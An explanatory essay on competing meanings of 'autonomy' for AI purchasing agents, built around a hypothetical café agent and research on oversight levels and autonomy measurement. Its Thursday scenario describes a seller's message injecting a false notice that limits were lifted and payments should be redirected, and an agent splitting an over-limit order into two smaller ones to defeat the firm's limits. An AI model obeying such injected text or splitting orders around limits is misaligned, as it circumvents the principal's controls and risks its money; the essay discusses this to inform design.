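# What makes an AI agent autonomous: working without human oversight, or behaving predictably under stress

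## AI agents that buy, sell and pay, and the words used to describe them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by placing orders, running code or sending messages. Companies now sell agents that shop, negotiate and pay on behalf of people and firms, and these agents are usually called "autonomous". People can disagree about whether the same agent is autonomous, because some mean that nobody approves its orders, while others mean that its behavior is predictable even when prices jump.

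Some of this disagreement is about words, and the two could settle that part by defining their terms. The rest is about whether working without oversight tends to lead to sensible behavior, a factual question that only evidence can settle. Anyone who hands money to an agent hopes for both.

### A purchasing agent on two days

A hypothetical firm with three cafés uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The firm gives the agent a monthly budget of $20,000, forbids any single order above $500, and tells it to keep the cafés stocked at the lowest reasonable cost. The agent can read stock counts, query a price feed (a data service that reports suppliers' current prices), exchange messages with sellers, and pay by company card. An operations manager can see each order in a log, cancel orders, and switch the agent off.

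On an ordinary Tuesday, milk and paper cups run low. The agent compares suppliers and places six orders totaling $870, the largest being $310 for coffee beans. The manager reads the log at lunch and changes nothing. Twenty-two such days would cost $19,140, just within the budget.

On Thursday the price feed fails but keeps returning Wednesday's prices, so nothing looks wrong. The cup supplier triples its prices, and the agent finds out only at checkout, where the usual $180 order now costs $540, which is $40 over the limit. A message from another seller contains, below the delivery details, a false notice that the firm has lifted its order limit and wants payments sent to a new account.

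The agent could stop and ask the manager, look for another supplier, or let the cups run out. It could also split the order into two of $270, which would stay within the firm's written limits but defeat their purpose. It might believe the seller's message. The limits cap the loss only loosely, since no rule prevents the agent from spending the full $20,000 in one morning by placing 40 orders of $500.

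Everything that happened that Thursday is plausible. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, an article on research Visa commissioned, lists unsolved problems in agent payments, including a malicious prompt that redirects an agent's spending. In late 2025 Microsoft ran a simulated marketplace with 100 virtual customers and 300 virtual businesses. The agents were open to manipulation and struggled when they had too many options, according to PaymentsJournal's *Agentic AI Is Still Prone to Human-Type Mistakes*.

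### Who acts, who watches, and who may step in

The café firm is the agent's *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. Economists have long studied how principals get agents to do what they want, and one of their central findings is that no contract covers every contingency. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) extend this finding to specifications of an AI system's goal. In their comparison, the principal is the designer who specifies the goal. The café's instruction to buy at the "lowest reasonable cost", for example, does not specify whether the agent should pay triple for cups. Hadfield and Koh leave open the design question of when an agent should fill such a gap itself and when it should defer to a human.

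An *intervention* is a human act that changes what the agent does, such as approving, correcting or stopping it. If the firm made the manager approve every order, there would be six interventions on Tuesday. If the manager cancelled the second $270 order on Thursday, that would also be an intervention. Interventions can also be unplanned. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a test around Black Friday 2026 in which the advertising group Dentsu gave two shopping agents a credit card and price caps. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and staff had to clear them by hand before the test could continue.

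An agent is under *oversight* when a person can watch it and intervene, whether or not anyone does. The agent was under oversight throughout the ordinary Tuesday, because the manager read the log and could have cancelled any order, but chose not to. Suppose instead that the manager spends the day on a flight without internet and nobody else can open the log. The agent still runs without interruption, but it has no oversight because nobody can intervene. "It ran all day without human intervention" is true of both days, so a reader can't tell from that sentence whether the agent had oversight.

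Commercial products already separate human oversight from human intervention. The American retailer Walmart announced Agent Profiles in October 2026 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a customer can set a spending limit for an agent or require approval for each transaction, and in either case can monitor the agent's purchases separately and revoke its access at any time. A customer who approves each transaction intervenes in every purchase, while one who sets only a spending limit can still oversee the agent but may never intervene.

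How much people intervene also depends on the arrangements around an agent, at least as much as on its software. Meta's shopping agent Muse can buy from Walmart through a dedicated connection, the Agent Gateway. There it may complete a checkout alone within the customer's limits, although Walmart can still ask for an extra approval. Outside the gateway, Walmart requires a human to approve every purchase by an agent, as etailment's *Walmart* (2026) reports.

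A procurement agent from the Russian company Sber2B shows a third pattern, continuous human oversight with few interventions. The agent searches for suppliers, collects and compares offers, and drafts the contract, while a specialist can approve or correct its actions at any moment. In one project, by the company's own account in CNews' *«Сбер2B» запустил ИИ-агента для закупок* (2026), the manager answered a couple of clarifying questions and then made the final decision by approving the purchase.

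### Automation, capability, authority and reliability

*Automation* means moving a task from a person to a machine. A rule that orders 5,000 cups whenever stock falls below 2,000 automates purchasing without any judgement. The café's agent automates the same task but also chooses the supplier, the quantity and the moment. Unilever uses agents on the selling side. PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 2 million of the company's roughly 20 million yearly orders arrive as emails, PDFs, spreadsheets and photographs of paper forms, and that five agents now read, check and enter each of these in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes. The time saved measures automation but doesn't show how much the agents decide or who checks them.

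*Capability* is what an agent can do, and *authority* is what others permit it to do. The café's agent can buy a $3,000 espresso machine but lacks the authority. On Thursday, it has the authority to buy at the best price but can no longer find that price because the feed is broken. Authority can also depend on more than one party. In the test behind Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), reporters gave Muse $200 for holiday gifts. The agent asked for approval before each purchase and stayed within budget, but 11 times it could not proceed. For instance, it could not buy a $17 toy from Kohl's, even with its principal's approval, because the department store does not accept purchases by outside agents.

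Principals can widen an agent's authority step by step. Lio, a start-up that sells negotiating agents to large firms, begins with people reviewing every round of a negotiation. In an interview summarised by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, its chief executive says that customers later raise the sums the agent may settle alone from thousands of dollars to tens and even hundreds of thousands, while specialists stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. He has a product to sell, but in the sequence he describes, the customer grants authority after watching the agent work and can withhold it even from a capable agent.

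*Reliability* covers how consistently an agent performs across runs and conditions, how well people can foresee its failures, and how limited the harm is when it fails. An agent that buys the right cups once has shown capability, but the firm would need to see many purchases under different conditions to judge its reliability.

In a benchmark that Visa published in November 2026, 22 AI models each made three attempts at 15 shopping tasks. The model had to learn what a customer needed through conversation, then decide whether to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs, but they passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still decided to buy. The tests stopped before checkout and payment, so they measure decisions rather than money lost. Two months earlier, Visa's chief product officer had argued in *Your AI Just Bought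 You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026) that model capability was not the issue and that the challenge was making such buying "secure, permissioned, and reliable enough to scale". He was right to separate permission and reliability from capability, but the benchmark suggests that capability was still something of a problem too.

### What such agents do in late 2026

Purchases by AI agents have grown very fast from a very low base. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counts only orders that an agent itself placed, not sales that AI merely influenced. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts such orders between 26 and 30 November at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, with an average value of $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Muse accounted for 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November.

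The multiple is a better guide to 2025 than to the present size of the market. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found agents placing orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but making well under 1% of purchases, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Mastercard's chief executive spoke of "early days" on the company's third-quarter earnings call, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* cites the software company Salesforce as saying that only about 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy for them, while most use AI to research prices and products. Even fewer, 6%, would let an agent make a purchase without a human check, according to the survey behind PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*,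 though more than half would let one search and compare.

Software also pays other software, usually for data or computing time. The largest record Visa examined is for x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025. By 21 April 2026, it had carried 109.6 million transactions worth about $15.0 million, or about 14 cents each, although Visa's article describes the average as a fraction of a cent. For payments this small, having a person approve each one would cost more than the purchase.

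The sums per decision are larger in corporate procurement. The firm Vertice (2026) says its agent has carried out more than 4,000 software negotiations, covering $500 million of spending, with average savings of 18%. These figures come from the company selling the agent, and its announcement does not include the number of negotiations that went wrong.

Sellers use agents to answer customers. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that Salesforce expected a third of retailers to have a shopping agent on their websites during the last week of November, and that the sports retailer Hibbett says its agent handles 90% of its main shopping journeys. Neither figure measures how often an employee had to take over.

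Firms have traded and set prices with learning algorithms for longer, and these algorithms need no language model. In an earlier draft of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh point to evidence of collusive pricing after algorithms entered Germany's retail petrol market in 2017. They also describe a theoretical model, with no real money at stake, in which trading algorithms learned to collude because random noise had steered them away from aggressive trades. The model is still a useful warning for the café firm, because software can settle into a pattern that none of its principals chose.

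### Four meanings of "autonomous"

In much of this commercial material, "autonomous" means working without people involved. Vertice offers its negotiating agent either "autonomously end to end" or as a copilot for teams that want to review each round, so the word applies only when no one is reviewing each round. Reuters defines agentic AI by "limited human involvement", and Hadfield and Koh write of complex tasks done with "little direct oversight from humans". The last two phrases are not equivalent, because intervening in a task is different from overseeing it.

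Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have used "autonomous" in other ways, and four criteria cover the main ones. The *absence criterion* is how far an agent acts without human intervention or oversight. The *range criterion* is how far it reaches its goals by itself across many uncertain conditions. The *self-government criterion* is how far its goals, or the control of its behaviour, are its own. The *stress criterion* is how predictable its behaviour stays when nobody steps in and conditions turn bad because of faults, overload, scarcity, market shocks or hostile counterparties.

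## Autonomy as acting without human intervention

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is an early source of the view that autonomy means acting without human intervention. It reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance and how the operator's role depends on the degree of automation. The report became known for its ten-level scale. At the lowest level, a person makes every decision. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action but carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it. Further up, the computer acts first and reports afterwards, at one level only if the person asks. At the top, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

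In the lower part of the scale, moving up reduces intervention because the person makes fewer decisions. In the upper part, it reduces oversight, since people hear about an action too late to stop it or never hear about it. A job can also involve a lot of oversight and hardly any intervention. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

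Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, applied the idea to software. Autonomy is the first of their four properties of an agent, and it means that agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have "some kind of ...". The word "direct" allows a principal to set a budget beforehand, while "or others" excludes an agent that waits for another program to approve its orders. The requirement of control suggests self-government, and the later definitions discussed below mostly drop it. In one of the paper's imagined examples, which is close to today's shopping agents, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and, without prompting, looks up the cheapest and most convenient ways to travel there.

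The best-known scale is for cars and comes from SAE International, an engineers' association. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise its six levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 0, the human driver does everything. Level 1 adds a single assistance system, and level 2 combines several automated functions while the driver stays engaged. At level 3, the car handles all aspects of driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver intervention under specific conditions, and at level 5, it needs no driver under any conditions.

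Up to level 4, each step reduces what the driver has to do. Level 5 only widens the conditions under which the car drives itself, because a level 4 car already drives without help under specified conditions. SAE's scale therefore mixes the absence criterion with the range criterion. SAE describes its levels as levels of "driving automation", but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted them into levels of autonomy for AI agents, ending with a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

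### Intervention or oversight in current definitions

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI. A summary of that paper, the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as having "a degree of autonomy", but doesn't specify what they are independent of. It is more specific about agentic AI, which it describes as several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with "minimal human supervision" and "limited human oversight". Both phrases allow for a little human oversight.

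*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and tests for agents, describes autonomy as an ability to operate "independent of human intervention or guidance" and credits the OECD for this description. The wording concerns intervention, but "guidance" may go too far, because the café's $500 limit is guidance, and an agent without any guidance would have no task. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of agentic AI and the law, avoids the problem by requiring only "minimal human intervention once objectives are set".

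Lassiter and Bent also reproduce four OECD grades of autonomy in action. In the lowest, the system only makes recommendations, and a human decides whether to act on them. With a human "in the loop", the system acts only if the human approves. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless the human stops it, and with the human "out of the loop", it acts without human involvement. The café's agent normally has a human on the loop, since the manager can cancel any order but need not approve one. If the manager is on a flight without internet, the human is out of the loop in practice, even though no setting has changed.

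### One purchasing agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to work without involving the user. Involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision, so the definition covers both intervention and oversight. The user can be a person or another AI agent. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates them with a research assistant whose model, tools and task are the same at every level.

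On a day like Tuesday, when milk and cups ran low, the café's purchasing agent can go through the same five levels without changes to its model or tools.

At level 1, the manager is an *operator*. The manager notices the shortage, decides what to buy and opens a supplier's website. The agent may suggest a cheaper brand of milk, but it orders nothing until the manager tells it to.

At level 2 the manager is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a shopping plan and the manager edits it. They might then split the work, with the manager negotiating over coffee beans while the agent buys milk and cups. The manager can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.

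At level 3 the manager is a *consultant*. The agent plans and buys, but it asks for preferences along the way, such as whether the cafés would accept thinner cups. The manager can pause the agent and request changes by message, but may not be able to take control or edit its work directly.

At level 4 the manager is an *approver*. The agent turns to the manager only when it lacks a password, reaches a failure it cannot resolve, or is about to take a consequential action. The manager can specify in advance which actions need approval, such as orders above $300. Under that rule, the agent asks for approval once on Tuesday, for the $310 order of coffee beans. On Thursday, when the cups cost $540, which is over the firm's limit, the agent asks what to do.

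At level 5 the manager is an *observer*. The agent makes every decision, and the manager can read the log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot cancel individual orders. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach to get around it. On Thursday, an agent designed this way could well split the cup order into two orders of $270 each.

The OECD's term "on the loop" describes the firm's setup better than any of the five levels, none of which fits exactly. As at level 5, the agent needs no approval for orders within the limit, but the manager can still cancel one order and let the rest go ahead, which is not possible at level 5.

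Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and its environment. The café's agent could do the same things at level 1 as at level 5, and only the manager's role changed. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it works through calculations all day without supervision. Meta's Muse is an existing example of this separation, since it may buy on its own inside Walmart's gateway but not outside it.

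Autonomy and capability can still influence each other, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. A firm has more reason to let an agent work alone if the agent is good at its job, but the firm can choose a lower level of autonomy anyway.

### Certificates and scores

If developers choose an agent's level, other people may want proof that the agent stays within it. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government institute, a non-profit or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, which is evidence that the agent behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and grant the certificate if the agent passed.

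Each certificate would hold only for a given set of tools and environment. The café's agent would need a new one if the firm let it open credit accounts with suppliers. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata and use it to decide which agents to combine. In a team of only level 1 agents, each would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so rarely that people could hardly steer it or find its errors.

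A certificate's level would be a weaker guide to risk than it might seem. Feng and colleagues consider a level 5 agent that earns money by itself about as risky as a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They also leave open how to stop users from approving requests without reading them. A level 4 certificate could show that the agent asks for approval, but not that the manager considers each request before approving it.

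An issuer would also need a way to measure the level. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) do this without running the agent, by inspecting its *orchestration code*, the software that connects a language model to its tools and routes information between them. They define autonomy as the ability of an AI system "to implement decisions without human oversight", but score *impact* as well as *oversight*. Impact depends on which actions the agent can take and in what environment. Oversight depends on how the code organises the agent's steps, when the agent consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing.

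| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Any action that code can perform |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Open access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration (oversight) | A fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible but finite interactions | Interactions with no set end |
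| Human in the loop (oversight) | The agent always consults the user | The agent consults the user about when to stop | The agent never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the scoring consists of reading the agent's settings. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, one parameter determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, runs until it receives a command to stop, or never waits for a human. Other settings determine whether the agent can run code and how many rounds of interaction it may have. The café's agent would score in the middle for actions, because it has a few preset tools, and in the middle for observability, because it keeps a log. It would score high on the human-in-the-loop attribute, because it doesn't have to ask anyone.

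Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight scored high for actions, and seven scored high on the human-in-the-loop attribute. In one of those seven, Dream Team, one subagent consulted a person, but the subagents that did the work did not. All ten kept at least a log. Most could therefore run without intervention while leaving people some means of oversight, although a log that only developers can interpret gives ordinary users little oversight.

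Cihon and colleagues go beyond the absence criterion by scoring impact. If the café firm let its agent run any code but required the manager to approve every step, the agent's score for actions would rise even though people were more involved than before. Because the method scores each attribute separately, a reader interested only in human involvement can still find that information.

Both teams recognise that code inspection also cannot show how an agent and its user behave together once the agent is running. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an *assisted evaluation*. A tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester offers approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

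This procedure partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. If the café firm gave the agent a better model that needed less advice, its measured level of autonomy could rise even though the design still gave the manager the same role.

### Why the absence of people is worth measuring

Human involvement is easier to observe than most properties of an agent. Lassiter and Bent's compendium includes a *human intervention rate*, the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to step in:

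intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Here N is the number of tasks, and each h is 1 if someone stepped in during that task and 0 if nobody did. If each of Tuesday's six orders counts as a task, the rate was 0 because nobody stepped in. It would have been 1 if the manager had approved every order, and about 0.17 if only the coffee beans had needed approval. Anyone with the log can calculate the rate without knowing how the model works.

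The ten AutoGen applications offer some evidence that raters can agree about human involvement too. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.65 for the human-in-the-loop attribute, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. These figures are rough because there were only ten applications, but they suggest that it is easier to tell from the code whether an agent consults people than whether people can follow what it does. Oversight also depends on who could open the log and who was awake, though an investigator can usually find that out.

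The criterion also applies regardless of how well the agent performs. An agent that buys 5,000 cups of the wrong size without oversight is as autonomous as one that buys the right size. This makes the criterion useful for studying whether agents that work alone are reliable. If the definition required reliability, all autonomous agents would be reliable by definition, and there would be nothing to test.

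This definition is most useful in practice for identifying who could have prevented a harm. Suppose the café's agent spends the whole $20,000 in one morning on 40 orders of $500. If the manager approved each order, the manager had 40 chances to stop it. If the manager could only cancel orders, they could have saved most of the money by checking the log after the fifth order and stepping in. If the manager was on a plane and nobody else had access, no one could have acted that morning, and an inquiry would turn to whoever decided to leave the agent unattended. An inquiry into blame would have to start with who could have prevented the loss, though that alone would not settle who is to blame. Cihon and colleagues give accountability and liability among their reasons for measuring autonomy, and the EU's AI Act also describes autonomy in terms of independence from human involvement.

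### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) base their argument on a view of autonomy as acting without human intervention. They describe a shift towards systems that combine and execute tasks "without direct human involvement" and make plans for situations that nobody specified beforehand. They place agents on a sliding scale of autonomy and argue that the risks to people grow as users cede more control.

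The argument depends on this meaning of autonomy. Each decision that people hand over to an agent removes a chance for them to catch a mistake, so an agent higher on the scale leaves them fewer chances, and a fully autonomous agent leaves none. If autonomy instead meant behaving predictably under stress, hardly anyone would object to building a fully autonomous agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar conclusion. They consider full autonomy undesirable because the principal loses control, unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are significantly limited. Yet they define a fully autonomous system as one that is *able* to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and such a system can still be overseen. The café firm could build an agent that never needs help and also keep a manager with an off-switch.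 Their argument is a strong one against removing the manager, but it does not show that the firm should avoid building such a capable agent.

How common full autonomy is also depends on which meaning is used. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if full autonomy means that nobody can oversee the agent. If it only means completing a task without intervention, shopping agents that complete purchases on their own within a customer's spending limit already come close. Even level 5 in Feng's scheme retains an emergency off-switch, so someone can still stop the agent.

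Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can build up over many steps when nobody corrects them. But they describe two situations in which developing such an agent may be justified. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. The other is a task with information so complex that users cannot follow it, and their corrections introduce errors the agent would have avoided. If that happens often, handing over control does not always increase risk. Evidence is needed on how often people prevent errors and how often they add them, and the results may differ between cup orders and corporate contracts.

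### The supervisor who goes to lunch

If autonomy means the absence of oversight, an agent can become more autonomous without changing at all. When the café's manager goes to lunch at noon, nobody is watching the log, so the agent becomes more autonomous even though its model, tools, budget and instructions are the same. It becomes less autonomous when the manager returns. The firm could make it more autonomous by giving the manager a second job. A careless manager who never reads the log would also record fewer interventions than a careful one, so the careless manager's agent would appear more autonomous.

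This objection looks serious because the criterion seems to describe the arrangement around an agent rather than the agent itself. A buyer who reads "autonomous" on a product page expects to learn about the software, not about whether a manager is watching it.

A defender can reply that autonomy is a relation between an agent and the people who might direct it. When parents go out for the evening, their teenager is home alone, and that is a good description even though the teenager hasn't changed. The definitions mention the other side of the relation. Wooldridge and Jennings refer to intervention by "humans or others", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to "external direction or control". The lunch break is also highly relevant to someone investigating why $20,000 left the firm's account between noon and one o'clock.

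The reply is sound, but it limits how people can use the word. If autonomy is a relation, a seller cannot truthfully call an agent autonomous without saying how customers will supervise it.

Feng's definition gives a different answer because it depends on the agent's design rather than on whether the manager is present. A level 4 agent is still at level 4 while the manager is at lunch: it finds that the cups cost $540, asks the manager what to do, and waits. The design also determines what an agent does when nobody answers, and a small setting can change this. An AutoGen agent that asks for human input after every step will normally stop until it receives an answer. If the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it still asks after every step but may continue after a delay without a human present.

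Judging autonomy by design gives a more stable answer, but design alone doesn't show who could have prevented a harm. A level 5 agent has an off-switch whether the manager is at a desk or on a plane, but whether anyone could have pressed it on Thursday depends only on where the manager was. A firm would therefore have to record both how much involvement the agent's design requires and during which hours a person could actually step in.

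Two agents could match on both counts and still behave differently when the price feed keeps returning Wednesday's prices. One might notice that the prices haven't changed and hold its orders until it can check them, while the other might buy everything at triple the usual cost.

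## Autonomy as the range of conditions an agent can handle alone

By the range criterion, an agent that copes with a frozen price feed is more autonomous than one that doesn't, even if both work with equally little supervision. The most exact version of this idea comes from control engineering, the field behind autopilots and thermostats. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals under a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all of the goals despite all of the uncertainties, without external intervention.

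On this definition, calling an agent "autonomous" is incomplete without stating its goals and the uncertainties it can handle, just as "optimal" means little without a criterion. The café firm would have to list goals, such as keeping milk in stock within the budget, and uncertainties, such as late deliveries and price rises. Only uncertainties that affect the goals count. In an example from Antsaklis, the designer of an autopilot can ignore the cabin's interior unless it changes the aircraft's weight. The café's agent might be autonomous for buying milk when a supplier runs out, but not for buying coffee when the price feed fails.

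Uncertainty is part of the definition because a system that faced none could follow a fixed plan. An airport train and a car crossing a city may both carry passengers with nobody driving. The train runs on closed rails and has to deal with little more than varying crowds at each station, but the car has to cope with pedestrians, bad weather and drivers who change lanes without warning.

For Antsaklis, it doesn't matter how a system copes, but others disagree. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of definitions, quotes the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perception and learning. If a programmer gave the café's agent a good rule for every kind of supplier failure, Antsaklis would call it autonomous under those failures, but Russell and Norvig would call it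 much less autonomous.

### Multiplying goals by uncertainties

Some people object to degrees of autonomy altogether. eVTOL News, a trade publication on electric aircraft, argues that "autonomous" is binary, because an actor either performs a task autonomously or has supervision. Antsaklis's definition also gives a yes or a no for any fixed pair of lists. Degrees come in when people compare systems whose lists differ, and for this he proposes a simple formula:

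level of autonomy = (measure of the goals) × (measure of the uncertainties)

The measure of the goals should reflect their number, importance and complexity. The measure of the uncertainties should reflect their number, size and frequency.

Suppose the café firm is choosing between two agents. The *generalist* can place 10 kinds of order, from milk to cleaning products, and can handle two kinds of disturbance, a supplier running out of stock and a price rise. The *specialist* can place only four of those kinds of order (milk, coffee, cups and napkins), but it can handle six kinds of disturbance: the same two, a declined card, and a price feed that freezes, goes offline or lists prices in the wrong currency. If every kind of order and every kind of disturbance counts as one, the generalist scores 10 × 2 = 20 and the specialist scores 4 × 6 = 24.

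By this count, the product is the number of combinations of order and disturbance that an agent can handle, and the specialist handles four more. That doesn't make the specialist the better purchase, since it can't order cleaning products for a firm that also needs them.

The specialist's lead also depends on how the firm counts disturbances. The three price-feed faults could reasonably count as one kind. The specialist would then cope with four kinds and score 4 × 4 = 16. The generalist cannot handle feed faults, so its score would stay at 20 and it would take the lead.

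A principal can also trade one factor for the other. Antsaklis points out that a self-driving car can achieve more goals if it stays in one lane or drives only in good weather. Similarly, the café firm's agent might manage more kinds of order if the firm restricted it to a few suppliers with fixed prices. The same agent therefore has many possible pairs of lists, and Antsaklis defines its maximum level of autonomy as the largest product that any pair gives.

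### The washing machine and the ant

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a related scheme, with three axes, for vehicles and robots with no operator aboard. A working group sponsored by NIST, the US standards institute, developed it in 17 workshops starting in 2003. *Human independence* depends, for example, on how much of a mission's time people spend intervening and how much of the plan they make. *Mission complexity* rises with the number of subtasks, the precision they require and the need to replan. *Environmental complexity* rises when the surroundings change quickly, are hard to perceive, or leave few workable choices.

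The human independence axis alone is a version of the absence criterion. The working group added the other two axes because of cases like the washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle but which hardly anyone would call highly autonomous. The extra axes also distinguish the café agent's ordinary Tuesday from the start of its bad Thursday, when the manager was equally uninvolved but the environment was much more complex.

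At its first workshop, the ALFUS group used "level of autonomy" to cover all three axes. It later reserved that term for human independence and called the three axes together "contextual autonomous capability", so ALFUS does not redefine autonomy as range. By this convention, a washing machine could have a high level of autonomy despite low scores for its mission and environment. Huang and colleagues discuss the same issue for an ant and a robot that both act without human help. Both might have the highest level of autonomy, in very different contexts.

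More recent work on AI agents is divided in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the complexity of an agent's goals and the generality of its skills as dimensions separate from autonomy. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* combines range and absence of oversight by defining agentic systems as those that can "pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision".

### A script left running overnight

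The range criterion is most convincing when nobody is watching. Suppose the café firm uses a simple script that reorders cups from one supplier whenever stock runs low. If the supplier's website goes down overnight, the script keeps sending the same order until the cafés run out of cups. An AI agent finds another supplier, checks the price against its limit and places the order.

Nobody was awake to intervene in either case. The script and the agent are therefore equally autonomous under the absence criterion, which seems wrong. The range criterion distinguishes them because the script reaches its goal only if its one supplier is working, while the agent can also reach it when that supplier fails. A VentureBeat article by Sean Falconer, who works for the software company Confluent, applies ALFUS to AI agents in the same way. He considers an agent that sorts files in a single folder fundamentally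 less autonomous than one that does complex work across the open internet, even if both are equally supervised.

The criterion also avoids the problem of the manager who goes to lunch, because it depends on how much help an agent *needs* rather than how much it gets. In a second version of Antsaklis's definition, a system's level of autonomy falls as it needs more interventions. A simple thermostat needs residents to change its setting when they leave or go to bed, while a smart one can use occupancy sensors and so has a higher level. A manager who ignores the log cannot raise an agent's level, because the agent still needed help.

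The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a guide for legal debates, instead treats autonomy as a relation to a human operator, which the system's technical features alone cannot define. That view suits an inquiry into a loss, but the range criterion is more useful to a firm deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight, because the firm needs to know beforehand what conditions the agent can handle.

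### No agreed unit of uncertainty

Using the formula across different agents requires a measure of uncertainty, and people don't agree on one. Antsaklis's example shows how much the choice matters. He scores SAE's six levels of driving automation in two ways. The goal, driving as well as a human under any normal road conditions, counts as 10 at every level. In the first method, he multiplies this by a score for the uncertainties the car can handle. In the second, he divides it by a score for the interventions the car needs, which he lowers in even steps from level 1 to level 4.

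| Driving level | 10 × uncertainties handled | 10 ÷ interventions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Both versions put the levels in the same order, but going from level 4 to level 5 raises the score by a quarter in one and multiplies it by 20 in the other. Antsaklis assigned all of these inputs for illustration, and they are not measurements of cars. A claim that one car is "twice as autonomous" as another would depend on which numbers the speaker had assigned.

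Antsaklis also suggests *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty that does have a unit, the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and six have about 2.6 bits. If each agent's disturbances are equally likely, the generalist scores 10 × 1 = 10 and the specialist about 10.3. But suppose stock shortages and price rises each make up 45% of the specialist's disturbances, and the other four 2.5% each. Its entropy falls to about 1.6 bits and its score to about 6.3, well below the generalist's.

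Calculating entropy therefore requires a list of disturbances and a probability for each, and a firm rarely knows either for certain. Entropy also doesn't measure how much damage a disturbance can do. A false notice that could cost the firm $20,000 counts the same as a late delivery of napkins if both are equally likely.

The ALFUS working group tried another measure of environmental complexity, the number of choices available to a robot divided by the number that would work. If the café's agent can buy from 12 suppliers, the ratio is 2 when six of them would do and 12 when only one would. The group saw a weakness in this measure too. A railway and a tunnel through rubble may each give a robot only one possible path, and if that path works, the ratio is 1 in both cases, even though the tunnel is much harder to get through.

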